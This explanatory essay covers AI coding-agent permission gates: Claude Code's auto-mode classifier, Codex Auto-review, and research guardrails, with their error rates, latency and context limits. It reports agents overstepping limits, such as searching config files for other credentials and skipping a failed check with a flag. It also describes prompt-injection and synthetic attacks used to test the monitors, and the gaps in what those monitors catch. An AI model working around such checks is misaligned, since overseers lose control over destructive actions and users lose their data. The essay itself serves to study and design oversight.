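# Separating rule interpretation from action in AI agent systems: the costs and the regress of interpreters

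## What does it mean to separate the interpreter of a rule from the agent that acts?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and send messages while it works on a task a person has given it. Agents work under rules about what they may do, and people write many of those rules in ordinary language, which can be read in more than one way. In the simplest arrangement, the agent interprets the rules itself and then acts. In some systems, a second model, a fixed program or a person decides what the rules mean for each action the agent proposes, and the agent is responsible only for acting.

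Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A programmer tells Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a version-control system such as git, with copies that can sit on the programmer's own machine and on a server the team shares. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks out those that match a pattern, and issues a command to delete them. The programmer may have wanted this, or may have meant only the copies on their own machine, in which case the command destroys other people's work, perhaps permanently. Someone or something has to decide whether the request covers the deletion.

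The agent that pursues the task and proposes the deletion is the *actor*. The *interpreter* is the separate model, program or person that decides what a rule means for the proposed action. If the action cannot run without the interpreter's approval, the interpreter is also a *gate*. Ordinary software called the harness sits between the two and carries out the actor's commands or holds them back, so the interpreter's verdict can stop an action only if the harness enforces it.

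The rule in the branch case is roughly that the agent may destroy only what the user has authorised it to destroy. This rule and "do not share confidential material" are both *open-textured*, meaning that their words leave some cases undecided. An interpreter can get such a rule wrong in two ways. A *false block* is refusing an action that the rule, properly read, allows, such as deleting the server's branches when the user wanted them gone. A *miss* is allowing an action that the rule, properly read, forbids, such as deleting those branches when the user meant only the local copies. Both definitions assume that a proper reading exists, which may not be true for open-textured rules. In practice, someone has to label the cases before anyone can count the errors.

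### Forms of the split, and the reason for it

Interpreters differ in how much power they hold over the actor. An adviser gives its reading and leaves the decision to the actor. In Claude Code, for example, a program scans the web pages, files and other material that the agent is about to take in, and attaches a warning where something looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. The agent still chooses how to respond. A gate takes that choice away. A reviewer after the fact examines what the actor has already done. Claude Code does this when a subagent (a subsidiary agent to which the main agent has delegated part of the job) finishes. A check goes over the subagent's whole history of actions and, if it finds something suspicious, puts a security warning at the top of the subagent's report. Review after the fact suits actions that someone can undo, but it may come too late for the deleted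 branches, so most of the argument about separate interpreters concerns gates.

The interpreter can be a fixed program or a language model. A Claude Code user can write a rule that requires approval before any command beginning with "git push", and the harness will apply it the same way every time, whatever the agent's reasons for pushing. But the harness compares strings of characters, so the rule does not match if the agent puts an extra option between "git" and "push", as Anthropic warns in its configuration reference. A language model can take rules in prose and judge what a command would do, however the agent phrases it, but its verdict is less certain. If a user tells Claude in conversation not to push, the model that checks commands will treat that as a reason to block a push. However, the software may lose the instruction when it condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends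 a fixed deny rule for users who need a hard guarantee.

The case for separating the interpreter from the agent that acts rests on what developers optimise the agent to do. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) justifies the design of OpenAI's gate on the grounds that the main agent's job is to complete the user's task, which creates "pressure to treat an approval boundary as just another obstacle to overcome". An agent can respond to this pressure without any hostile aim. Anthropic's incident examples include an agent that met an authentication error and searched configuration files for other credentials, and one that saw a deployment fail a preliminary check and retried it with a flag that skips the check. A reviewer whose only job is to decide whether an action should run is not under the same pressure to finish the task.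 The paper adds that developers can evaluate, monitor and improve an approval policy more easily when it has its own model call. It offers the argument about pressure as a rationale and reports no comparison with an agent that reviews its own requests, so the mechanism is plausible and some incidents support it, but the size of its effect is unknown.

The separation is also weaker than it may sound. In both systems below, the gate is a language model from the same company as the actor, running under different instructions.

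### Claude Code's auto mode

In Claude Code, the user was originally the interpreter and had to approve most commands and file changes one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many people click without reading. Other users had turned the prompts off. Auto mode replaces the user in this role with a classifier, a second model that labels each proposed action as one to allow or block.

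A proposed action meets up to three tiers, and most actions never reach the last one.

1. The harness compares the action with fixed rules. Tools that cannot change anything, such as reading files or searching text, go straight through, and so do actions that match a narrow rule the user has written. When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code (for example "allow every Python command"), because such a rule would keep the most dangerous commands away from the classifier.
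2. Edits to files inside the project directory go through as well. The user can inspect those later through version control. The harness makes an exception for certain protected files.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier: shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, the launching of subagents. In the design as Anthropic first described it, the classifier makes a quick yes-or-no pass with an instruction to err towards blocking, and reasons at length only about the actions that this pass has flagged.

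The command that deletes branches on the shared server is a shell command with effects outside the project, so it falls in the third tier. The outcome there depends on the classifier's prompt, which has a fixed part and a part that customers can edit.

The fixed part of the template, which is the same for every customer, sets out how the classifier should interpret the agent's actions and the user's authorisation. The classifier must judge a command by its real effect, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the contents of the script count, and a chain of joined commands counts as one action. The template is deliberately strict about authorisation. Anything the agent chose on its own initiative is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a question such as "Can we fix this?" does not count as an instruction to fix it. The classifier then considers block rules, exceptions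 and the user's intent, in that order, before it gives a verdict.

Anthropic inserts slots into this template to hold the policy. One describes the environment, meaning which repositories, storage locations and internal services count as inside the organisation. Another lists kinds of action to block; the original defaults held more than twenty such rules, against actions such as mass deletion, sending data to outsiders and disabling logs. A third lists exceptions. Anthropic has since divided the block rules into hard and soft denials. Hard denials hold whatever the user says. A listed exception overrides a soft denial, as does a message in which the user specifically describes the action the agent is about to take. In Anthropic's example, which is close to the branch case, a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push (which overwrites the history on the server), but a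 request to "force-push this branch" does.

So the classifier should block the mass deletion, and Anthropic says it would. The request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user might have meant only local branches. The harness then returns the refusal to the agent with a reason, which in most current sessions is just the name of the rule that matched. The agent may look for a safer route or ask the user. If the user replies by naming the deletion and the branches, that message can clear a soft denial, normally for that one action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the harness goes back to asking the user. This is *escalation*, which means passing a decision to a slower or higher authority.

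Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced auto mode as an optional research preview for one class of business customer. On 14 August 2026 the company began making it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, as of late November 2026, auto mode is the built-in starting mode from version 2.1.283 for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider, except for organisations that use the company's configuration for health-privacy law. From version 2.1.302, scripted runs with no person present start in manual mode, where the harness denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has set up a rule or another program to approve it. The original classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the default is now Claude Sonnet 5. For many sessions, the review runs on Anthropic's servers.

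The default policy has also changed to allow pushing code straight to a project's main branch, subject to checks on what the push contains. The original policy blocked such pushes. The actor and the rule about staying within what the user authorised have not changed, but the verdict is reversed, so much of what this interpreter does depends on the contents of the slots.

### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, instead relies first on a sandbox, a set of limits on its commands that the operating system enforces whatever the agent attempts. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, the standard profile for a project lets commands write inside the project folder, except in certain directories such as the one where git keeps its records. Commands can read most of the machine but cannot use the network. Under those settings, Codex can't carry out either reading of "clean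 up old branches" inside the sandbox, because deleting branches on the server needs the network and deleting local ones means writing to git's own directory.

An agent that needs to cross the boundary has to file an escalation request. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a harness that sends this request to a separate reviewing agent instead of to the user. The reviewer receives a condensed transcript and the exact action proposed, and it can run read-only checks, though it rarely does. It weighs the user's intent, the environment, the written security policy and the likely effect, and returns a decision with a rationale. It can approve a risky action that the user has explicitly requested. For the branch deletion, the reviewer therefore has to decide, as Anthropic's classifier does, whether "clean up" was an explicit request for the deletion.

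OpenAI accurately calls Auto-review a swap of reviewers, because it changes only who answers requests that would otherwise stop and wait for a person. It does not widen the sandbox or grant any new permission. Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and were not reviewed. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of those denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. OpenAI notes that the ratios depend on the kind of work and on how the user has set up the sandbox.

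When the reviewer denies an action, the agent receives the rationale and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The agent may continue only with a "materially safer alternative", and if it has none, it must stop and ask. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, end the agent's turn. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override denials for that class of action. As in auto mode, the policy has a standard text and a part that organisations can replace. OpenAI publishes the default wording in the open-source Codex repository.

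The available evidence suggests that users still have to switch Auto-review on. Vaughan (2026), in *The End of Code Review?*, an independent blog post from June, describes a default that sends every boundary-crossing request to the human user. In August, Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.147.0*, reported a new command-line flag that turns Auto-review on for one session, which would have little point if it were already on. Codex has changed quickly since then, reaching version 0.169.1 by 18 November 2026 according to *Codex Updates & Release Notes* from the aggregator Releasebot. OpenAI launched Auto-review in April with GPT-5.4 Thinking, at a low reasoning setting, as the reviewer, but according to Vaughan, a model specialised for reviewing had replaced it by June.

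In both systems, the interpreter does only part of the interpreting. Fixed software decides which actions need interpretation, and the rest run without review. In an example from OpenAI, an agent could alter a code-formatting package installed inside the project folder, which the sandbox permits, and the user's editor might then run the altered package outside the sandbox the next time the user saves a file. The agent would make no request, so the change would not be reviewed. The agent also continues to interpret rules after a refusal. It is the first to judge whether its new plan is "materially safer", a phrase open to interpretation, and the gate reviews that plan only if it also crosses the boundary.

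The classifier also still makes both kinds of error. In Anthropic's own tests of the original design, it blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and allowed 17% of a small set of real overreaching ones.

### Forerunners in access control and robotics

Computer security made a similar division long before language models. In access control, engineers distinguish a policy decision point from a policy enforcement point. The enforcement point intercepts each request for a resource, such as a database, and sends a description of it (who is asking, for which resource, and to do what) to the decision point. The decision point compares the description with the written policy and returns an answer such as "permit" or "deny", which the enforcement point carries out. XACML, a policy language that the standards body OASIS first approved in 2003, is built around this exchange. The motive was mainly administrative,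 since an organisation with hundreds of applications would rather keep its policy in one place than write it into each of them.

In the agent systems, the harness corresponds to the enforcement point and the classifier or reviewing agent to the decision point. The correspondence is imperfect because the decision points receive different inputs. A conventional one evaluates conditions on attributes that someone has already filled in, such as the requester's role ("accountant") or the file's label ("confidential"). An interpreter for an AI agent has to decide for itself, at the moment of action, questions such as whether a file is confidential, using only a conversation and a command.

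The roboticist Ronald Arkin described a closer example, the ethical governor, in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He named it after the governor that regulates a steam engine's speed. Arkin placed it between the part of an armed robot that selects actions and the machinery that performs them. Before the robot could use lethal force, the governor checked the proposed action against prohibitions and obligations that people had derived from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It allowed the action only if an obligation called for it and no prohibition ruled it out. Arkin's group demonstrated the idea in simulation.

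This is a full gate, because one component proposes actions and a separate one can block them. But its constraints were formal expressions, so people had already done most of the interpreting when they decided which conditions would represent a phrase such as "military necessity". In the newer systems, a language model does that interpreting after the agent proposes an action.

There are five objections to separating the interpreter from the agent that acts. A separate interpreter adds delay and expense to the work it reviews. It judges actions without the context that the agent gained by doing the task. It loses nothing when a useful action does not happen, so it may drift into *over-restriction*, blocking more than is justified given the value of the blocked actions. It is open to *capture*, meaning that its interpretations may come to serve a party that the rules are meant to constrain.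 Finally, it follows rules of its own, such as that a vague request does not authorise destructive actions, and these also need interpreting.

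## How much time, computation and money does a separate interpreter add?

The objection from delay and expense is the easiest of the five to quantify, but it covers three quantities. *Latency* is how long one action waits for a verdict. *Throughput* is the number of actions that get through per hour, which matters when many agents share an interpreter. *Expense* is what the review uses, mainly hardware and tokens, the fragments of text that providers count to measure how much a language model reads and writes.

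Reducing the computation a separate interpreter uses can increase the delay it adds. *AgentRedBench* (2026) describes a small model that scans what tools return to an agent. On one processor core, it takes about 39 milliseconds to scan a single item. In batches of 32, it averages about 20 milliseconds an item, so the core scans nearly twice as many in the same time. But a whole batch takes about 640 milliseconds, and an item may wait that long for its result.

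### The delay to an average action

For a gate with a quick check and a slow one, the average latency is:

**added delay per action = share of actions reviewed × (time of fast check + share escalated × time of slow check)**

An action is "escalated" when the fast check passes it to the slow one. In the snapshot of Codex from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of 10,000 actions (7.2%) went to the reviewer. In Anthropic's own traffic, Claude Code's fast check flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. Neither company gives times in seconds, but if the fast check takes 0.5 seconds and the slow one takes 5, a reviewed action waits an average of 0.5 + 0.085 × 5 = 0.925 seconds. Averaged over all actions, the delay is 0.072 × 0.925, or about 0.07 seconds.

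This calculation is only an illustration and doesn't describe either product, because the two shares come from different systems. OpenAI also calls its snapshot illustrative. The 8.5% is the share of harmless actions that the fast check flags, not the share of all actions, though harmless actions make up nearly all real traffic. The average delay depends most on the share of actions reviewed. If every action went to review, the average delay would be 0.925 seconds, almost fourteen times as long.

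The delay is also uneven across actions. Of the 10,000 actions, 9,280 would not wait at all, about 660 would wait half a second, and about 60 would wait five and a half seconds. In total, the automated checks would take about eleven minutes. After three of the seven denials, the agent stopped to ask the user. If the user took five minutes to answer each time, those stops would add another fifteen minutes.

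Whether the interpreter adds time depends on what it is compared with. If the user had approved each boundary crossing by hand, all 720 actions would have waited for a person. Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often under Auto-review. They accept that the design "sacrifices speed for security" compared with an agent that has full access and no gate.

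The formula leaves out what happens after a refusal. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the guard returns feedback and the agent plans again, sometimes repeatedly. The average time per step rose from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds, including both the guard's own time and the agent's extra planning. In the worst case, when the context was long and the agent used all its permitted attempts, the overhead reached 24.17 seconds.

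### Measured times, and why they differ so much

Most measurements come from a system's own developers, on hardware they chose. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) presents PolicyGuard-4B, a four-billion-parameter model that reads a policy and a web agent's actions and outputs one label, violation or no violation. As a gate on an H100 (a data-centre graphics processor), it took 26.8 milliseconds per call, while the agent took 2.86 seconds per action. Over a ten-step task, that adds about 0.27 seconds, or less than 1% of the agent's time. A general-purpose Llama model with 70 billion parameters was about as accurate on the same benchmark but took 305 milliseconds per example, against 22.5 for PolicyGuard-4B. PolicyGuard-4B had an advantage because it was trained on examples from that benchmark.

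The fastest time reported in a paper may cover only part of a review. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports 58 milliseconds for one safety classification, but a complete review, which also finds the applicable policy and separately decides whether to permit the action, averaged 240 milliseconds. In simulated office, banking and travel tasks, where only the permission decision was used to block actions, review took 1.33 seconds per normal task, compared with 4.80 seconds for a language-model judge. The time saved matters little if the agent then fails to finish the task, and agents completed 51 of 64 normal tasks under Jev-Guard, compared with 57 under the judge. The confidence intervals overlap, so this difference may be due to chance, although Jev-Guard also stopped 25 proposed actions in those tasks, while the judge stopped three.

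Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the best comparison in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, because they ran other groups' guardrails on the same agent, which used GPT-4o to plan household tasks in a simulator. The table gives each guardrail's own processing time per episode on safe tasks, and the length of the whole episode relative to the same agent's episodes without a guardrail.

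| Guardrail | How it decides | Guardrail time per episode | Episode length relative to no guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules | 0.00 s | 1.03 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, EMBGuard | One call to a fine-tuned model per check | 0.12–0.60 s | 0.96–1.15 |
| RoboGuard | A language model turns rules into formal constraints for each scene | 7.59 s | 2.77 |
| MADRA | Several language models debate the instruction | 9.72 s | 2.67 |
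| RoboSafe | A language model reasons about every low-level action | 22.81 s | 4.45 |

The last column understates the overhead of guardrails that refuse often, because stopping an episode early shortens it, which can bring the ratio below 1.

Much of the spread comes from how much text the interpreter writes, because a language model reads its input largely in parallel but writes its output one token at a time. Hu and colleagues trained a version of the same two-billion-parameter base model to write out its answer. It took 514 milliseconds, compared with 58 for the direct classifier, though prompts and training also differed. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) reports a similar gap between two guards on the same type of processor. Its own guard took 1.57 seconds a step and wrote 78 tokens on average, giving a decision, a reason that a person can act on and sometimes a question for the user. Llama Guard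 3 wrote three tokens and took 0.15 seconds. The agent needed 3.75 seconds a step, so the slower guard added about 42% to that time.

The time each call takes depends on the model and how it is served, as well as on output length. The guard in *StepGuard* (2026) writes 195.5 tokens a call, more than twice as many, yet takes only 0.6 seconds. The total delay also depends on the number of calls. StepGuard's 4.22 calls per task add 2.53 seconds, about 7% of the total time, while RoboSafe is slow mainly because it reasons afresh about every movement.

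An interpreter that outputs a single token mainly spends computation on reading its input. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production guard that aims to answer 90% of calls within 100 milliseconds. It caches the processed form of the fixed part of its prompt, so each call processes only the new request or response. It also rejects inputs longer than 4,096 tokens, which were 2.1% of production traffic. That limit would be a problem for an interpreter that has to read the transcript of a long coding session.

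Checking tool calls against fixed rules doesn't require a language model. AEGIS, which Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) describe as a firewall for agents, compares the text in a proposed tool call with 22 patterns and a set of written policies. Because it does very little interpretation, it added only 8.3 milliseconds at the median and 23.1 at the 99th percentile on a local machine.

### Four ways to cut the cost

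**Tiering** uses checks that need little computation to decide most actions, and a language model judges the rest. Claude Code and Codex both do this. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer that learns from an agent's past runs. This layer checks the order of the tool calls and where each argument came from. A language model judges only the cases that this layer and a list of trusted values leave undecided.

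*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) shows how much time and money tiering can save. Its gate reviews system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or start a process. An average coding task produced 28,167 decisions. The language model took 3.3 seconds and cost $0.00048 per decision, so sending it everything would have taken about 25.5 hours and cost about $13 per task. Sixty fixed rules settled 96.7% of the decisions and stored verdicts settled another 3.3%, leaving an average of 7.8 per task for the model. The gate still lengthened the average task from 60 seconds to 108 and raised its model costs by 38%, or about a third of a cent. The model calls account for only about 25 of the added seconds, so a formula that counts only checking time would have missed nearly half the delay.

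In a tiered system, the interpreter doesn't check actions that the first tier allows, so it can miss a change inside the project folder that later takes effect outside it. Fixed rules can't safely replace the interpreter for the remaining actions either. When Joos and Pradel removed the language model and denied every action that no rule allowed, the share of tasks the agent solved fell from 73% to 8%.

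Two-stage checking applies the same idea inside the interpreter. Under the assumed times, a slow check on every reviewed action would take 5 seconds instead of 0.925. The slow check reviews only the actions that the fast check flags, so it can't catch what the fast check misses. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of overreaching actions. The fast check accounts for 6.6 percentage points of that, and only those misses can be attributed to the faster design. The rest occurred when the slow check overturned correct blocks while clearing false ones.

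Caching stores work for reuse, and its risk depends on what the system stores. Anthropic gives both stages the same prompt apart from the final instruction, so the second stage can reuse almost all of the first stage's processing. This saves time and money without affecting the verdict. AgentBouncer stores verdicts, which is riskier because circumstances change. If it allows a script to run and an attacker then rewrites the script, the old approval still covers the new version, although any new file or address the script tries to reach would need a fresh decision. A stored verdict can also be too broad. In one run, the model allowed a harmless read of a file about the machine's processors and extended the permission to the whole system directory around it. A malicious tool later read a kernel setting there without review. Two of 340 attacks succeeded because of wrong approvals from the cache.

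The remaining option is to **run a reversible action before the verdict arrives** and undo it if the interpreter rejects it. With a review of 0.925 seconds and an agent that takes 2.86 seconds to produce its next step, the verdict would usually arrive in time to cause no delay. But the interpreter no longer prevents anything, so the method depends on knowing which actions can be undone, such as edits to files under version control, and which can't, such as sending data to a stranger. Joos and Pradel tested AgentSentinel, an earlier system that judges events after they occur, including irreversible ones, and kills the offending process. In 24 attacks the full harm happened anyway, and in 37 more it happened in part, as when a truncated upload still reached the attacker.

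### Who pays for the extra tokens

Who pays for a separate interpreter depends on how the system is priced and who runs it. A provider that charges a flat subscription may absorb the cost of review or count it against the customer's usage limit. A customer who pays by the token may pay for both models. An organisation that runs its own guard model pays for the processors even when they are idle.

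Customers may not know which of these applies to them. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer reports that the reviewer accounted for far more of a month's 12,092 turns than the models the team had selected, and asks whether this counts against paid usage. The replies don't settle the question, though one suggests returning to manual approval or loosening the policies if the reviewer uses too many tokens. This is one customer's dashboard, and turns are a poor measure of money because a review may be much shorter than a turn of coding work. Still, the exchange shows how expense can weaken the safeguard, because a customer who pays for each review has a reason to review less.

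### When the delay matters

A shared interpreter can be quick and still hold agents up. Suppose one interpreter handles reviews one at a time, with the fast and slow times assumed above. It can complete about 3,900 reviews an hour. If each agent takes a step every 2.86 seconds and sends 7.2% of its steps to review, about 43 agents would use all of that capacity. Waiting becomes a problem well before then. For requests that arrive at random, a standard result in queueing theory (the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula) gives:

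**average wait = u ÷ (1 − u) × 1.51 seconds**

Here *u* is the fraction of time the interpreter is busy, and 1.51 seconds is the average time left on a check when a new request arrives during it. This is longer than an average full check because requests are more likely to arrive during slow checks. With about 21 agents, the interpreter is busy half the time, and a request waits 1.5 seconds before its own check begins. With about 39 agents, it is busy 90% of the time, and the wait is nearly 14 seconds.

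A provider can remove this queue by paying to run more copies of the model, but that doesn't work when the queue is for a human reviewer. In AEGIS, a call that needs human approval suspends the agent completely for up to five minutes, so several agents that make such calls together will wait while one reviewer works through them. AEGIS also deliberately limits each agent to 100 requests a minute, although its median delay would allow more than 7,000.

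Apart from queues, the objection is strongest when steps are short, fast and irreversible. Wang and colleagues point out that a guardrail that intervenes before every action may directly lower a robot's control rate. A controller that issues ten commands a second leaves 100 milliseconds for each, which is enough for AEGIS's pattern matching but not for Jev-Guard's full review. Such a robot cannot always move before the review finishes, because it could hit someone standing in its way.

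Most work by coding agents is slower than this, and much of it is reversible. Deleting branches on a shared server is irreversible but seldom urgent. Under the assumed times, the slow path would delay the command by five and a half seconds, which is worth it for a chance to save a colleague's work.

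## What does an interpreter miss because it is not doing the task?

Before Claude Code proposes to delete branches from a shared server, it lists them, and it may check who last worked on each one and whether the main version of the project already contains its changes. The objection is that a separate interpreter, which has done none of this work, will misjudge actions that anyone who had done it would judge correctly. It may block the deletion because it doesn't know that the branches are obsolete, or allow it because it doesn't know that a colleague still uses one of them.

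The interpreter can get the missing context from the actor or gather it independently. The actor's account may be slanted towards finishing the task, which is the problem that developers introduced the interpreter to solve. Gathering the context independently takes time and computation and, taken far enough, amounts to doing the task twice.

How much it matters that the interpreter isn't doing the task depends on what information it lacks. The actor often has more information about the environment, such as who owns a branch, because it has looked. But it has no more information than the interpreter about what the user wants, provided the interpreter can read everything the user wrote.

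### What auto mode's classifier sees

Anthropic chose to withhold most of the agent's context from its classifier. In the original design, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and requests the agent asks the harness to carry out. Claude Code removes the agent's prose, the descriptions it attaches to its commands, and all tool outputs.

Removing the prose prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user implicitly approved the action earlier. Removing the tool results keeps out instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page or file. Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs these results. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address for "validation", and the agent obeys. The classifier never reads the file, but it can still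 detect that the user didn't ask for this. In a real case Anthropic describes, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account, a mismatch visible from the request and the command alone.

Anthropic also tried adding the agent's prose and the tool results, and the classifier did worse on a test set of real overreaching actions. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the verdict. Given only the tool calls, the classifier missed fewer bad actions than with either of the other inputs, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

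These results support the design only weakly. Anthropic gives no figures for either comparison, and its published results are based on just 52 overreaching actions. The first test also added the prose and the tool results together, so we can't tell which of them caused the harm, or whether the cause was slanted content or a longer text.

Anthropic accepts that its classifier misses some problems because it doesn't see query results or the agent's written reasoning. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name by querying the system or made it up. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else. The query results might have shown whose job it was, but the classifier would not have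 seen them. It also can't catch a harmless-looking action when only the agent's written reasoning reveals a harmful purpose. Anthropic says catching those actions takes a separate monitor that reads the reasoning.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly accepted something in the session as permission. For example, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of changes offered for merging), and the classifier took this to cover a force-push. It had the user's words and misjudged what they authorised, which suggests that missing context isn't its main weakness. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the prompt but found no change that did more good than harm. Missing context may contribute more to false blocks, but these were rare in Anthropic's own traffic.

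Delegation can also hide the user's request, because the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message in a subagent's transcript. Suppose the user says "clean up old branches" and the main agent tells a subagent to delete twelve named branches from the server. When a classifier checks the subagent, its input would then contain a specific request that appears to come from the user. Claude Code therefore also runs the classifier at the handoff, while the original conversation still shows that the main agent chose to delete those branches.

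### Facts that do not come from the agent

Anthropic later gave the classifier some of the missing context without relying on the agent's account. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared a set of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the environment: whether a repository is public or private, the current state of the git repository, and rules about where different kinds of data may go.

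Facts like these can decide a case. Pushing company code to a public repository is a leak, but the command may look almost identical to a routine push to a private one. Another git command discards all the changes that a programmer has not yet saved to the project's history. The classifier now receives git's current status before that command runs, which shows what work would be lost.

Apollo then tested the revised classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted, so neither figure estimates the miss rate in ordinary use. The added context may not account for the whole improvement, because the data-handling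 rules are policy and Anthropic doesn't separate their effect from that of the facts. Anthropic also doesn't report how the changes affected false blocks.

Even so, the result suggests that getting independent context need not take much work. Software can look up whether a repository is public without repeating the agent's work or trusting its account. However, developers have to choose these lookups in advance, so the lookups help with questions that recur across many projects. They are less likely to reveal that one team keeps an old-looking branch for a customer who still depends on it.

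### Interpreters that see more, or less

Showing an interpreter the environment doesn't ensure that it notices what matters there. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested models as guards for agents that operate a desktop computer. Each guard received the user's instruction, a screenshot, a structured description of the interface and the proposed action, and had to label the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best guard labelled 79.9% of 324 actions correctly, but no guard got more than 57% right on the 58 actions from tasks where the researchers had planted a hazard in the environment. The human annotators had the same information, so a lack of context doesn't explain why the guards disagreed with them.

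The researchers also ran an agent with and without the best guard on 45 tasks with planted hazards. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also holds other sites' history, which the agent should leave alone. Without the guard, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With it, the agent completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and the guard stopped the other two. The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one, stopped another unsafe run, and stopped one run that had been safe without it.

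*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues for showing a guard much less. Its guard decides whether the user has authorised a particular action, and would read only the user's raw message, so that text planted to mislead the agent never reaches it. But the guard tested in the paper received the whole conversation, though not the agent's reasoning or system prompt. One test case shows why the user's message alone may not be enough. The agent offers to pay a $1,000 bonus to Sarah Smith and asks for confirmation. The user replies, "Yes, confirmed. Submit the bonus." A guard that read only this message couldn't tell what the user had confirmed, because the reply gives neither the amount nor the employee's name, and the fictional company employs two people called Sarah.

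Auto mode's original design has the same difficulty with a bare "yes", because Claude Code removes the agent's question. Anthropic requires the user to describe the action specifically, so the user has to supply the context instead.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian combined their guard with two fixed checks. Depending on the model, the combined system stopped 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and allowed 75% to 92% of authorised ones. The second range comes from only 24 scenarios, and the study doesn't compare the guard with one that reads only the user's message. After the agent submits a bonus, one of the fixed checks looks for the payment in the ledger up to five times, half a second apart, so confirming this one fact without relying on the agent can take about two and a half seconds.

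Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, proposes a rule for combining independent evidence with the agent's own account. An *attested* fact comes from a component other than the agent under review, such as a measurement of the infrastructure. A *self-declared* fact comes from the agent, such as its stated intent. Only attested facts may support an approval. A self-declared fact may add a restriction but never remove one. In Goujon's example, an agent proposes a price discount and scores how well its plan fits the goals it works under. A low or missing score reduces the maximum discount, and a high score changes nothing.

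Under this rule, the agent's claim that the branches are obsolete would not count toward approving the deletion, but its admission that it hadn't checked would count against approval. The interpreter can then use what the actor says against its own action, which the actor has least reason to exaggerate. The proposal is untested, since Goujon's book is a conceptual preprint with no measurements. Goujon also acknowledges that a policy engine fed false context will return a "deterministic and false verdict", so the rule depends on the components that attest to the facts. It would do little about most of the misses Anthropic examined, because only the user can attest to what the user meant.

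### When should the better-informed party decide?

Economists have modelled the choice between a biased expert and an uninformed decision-maker. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a better-informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, asked when the receiver should let the informed party decide.

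In a standard version of the problem, the right action is a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the branches, 0 could stand for deleting nothing and 1 for the widest clean-up the user might have meant. The user's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the right one. The actor knows the right number but prefers an action larger by a fixed amount, its bias *b*.

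If the actor decides, it always overshoots by *b*, so the loss is *b*². An interpreter with no information does best by choosing the midpoint, 0.5. Its average loss is then the variance of the unknown number, 1/12 (about 0.083).

The interpreter could instead ask the actor and then decide. But if it believed an exact report, the actor would report a number that was too high by *b*, and if it subtracted *b* to compensate, the actor would exaggerate further. Sobel and Crawford showed that in equilibrium the actor reveals only which interval the number lies in. With *b* = 0.1, the most informative report has two intervals, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and the interpreter responds with the middle of the reported interval, 0.15 or 0.65. When the right number is 0.3, the actor wants 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so it gains nothing by misreporting on either side of 0.3. The average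 loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³) ÷ 12, or about 0.031.

The dividing line is at 0.5 − 2*b*, so once *b* reaches 0.25, only one interval is left and the actor's report carries no information. The table gives the average loss for a small and a large bias.

| Who decides, and with what information | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The actor, which knows the right action | 0.010 | 0.160 |
| The interpreter, after the actor's most informative report | 0.031 | 0.083 |
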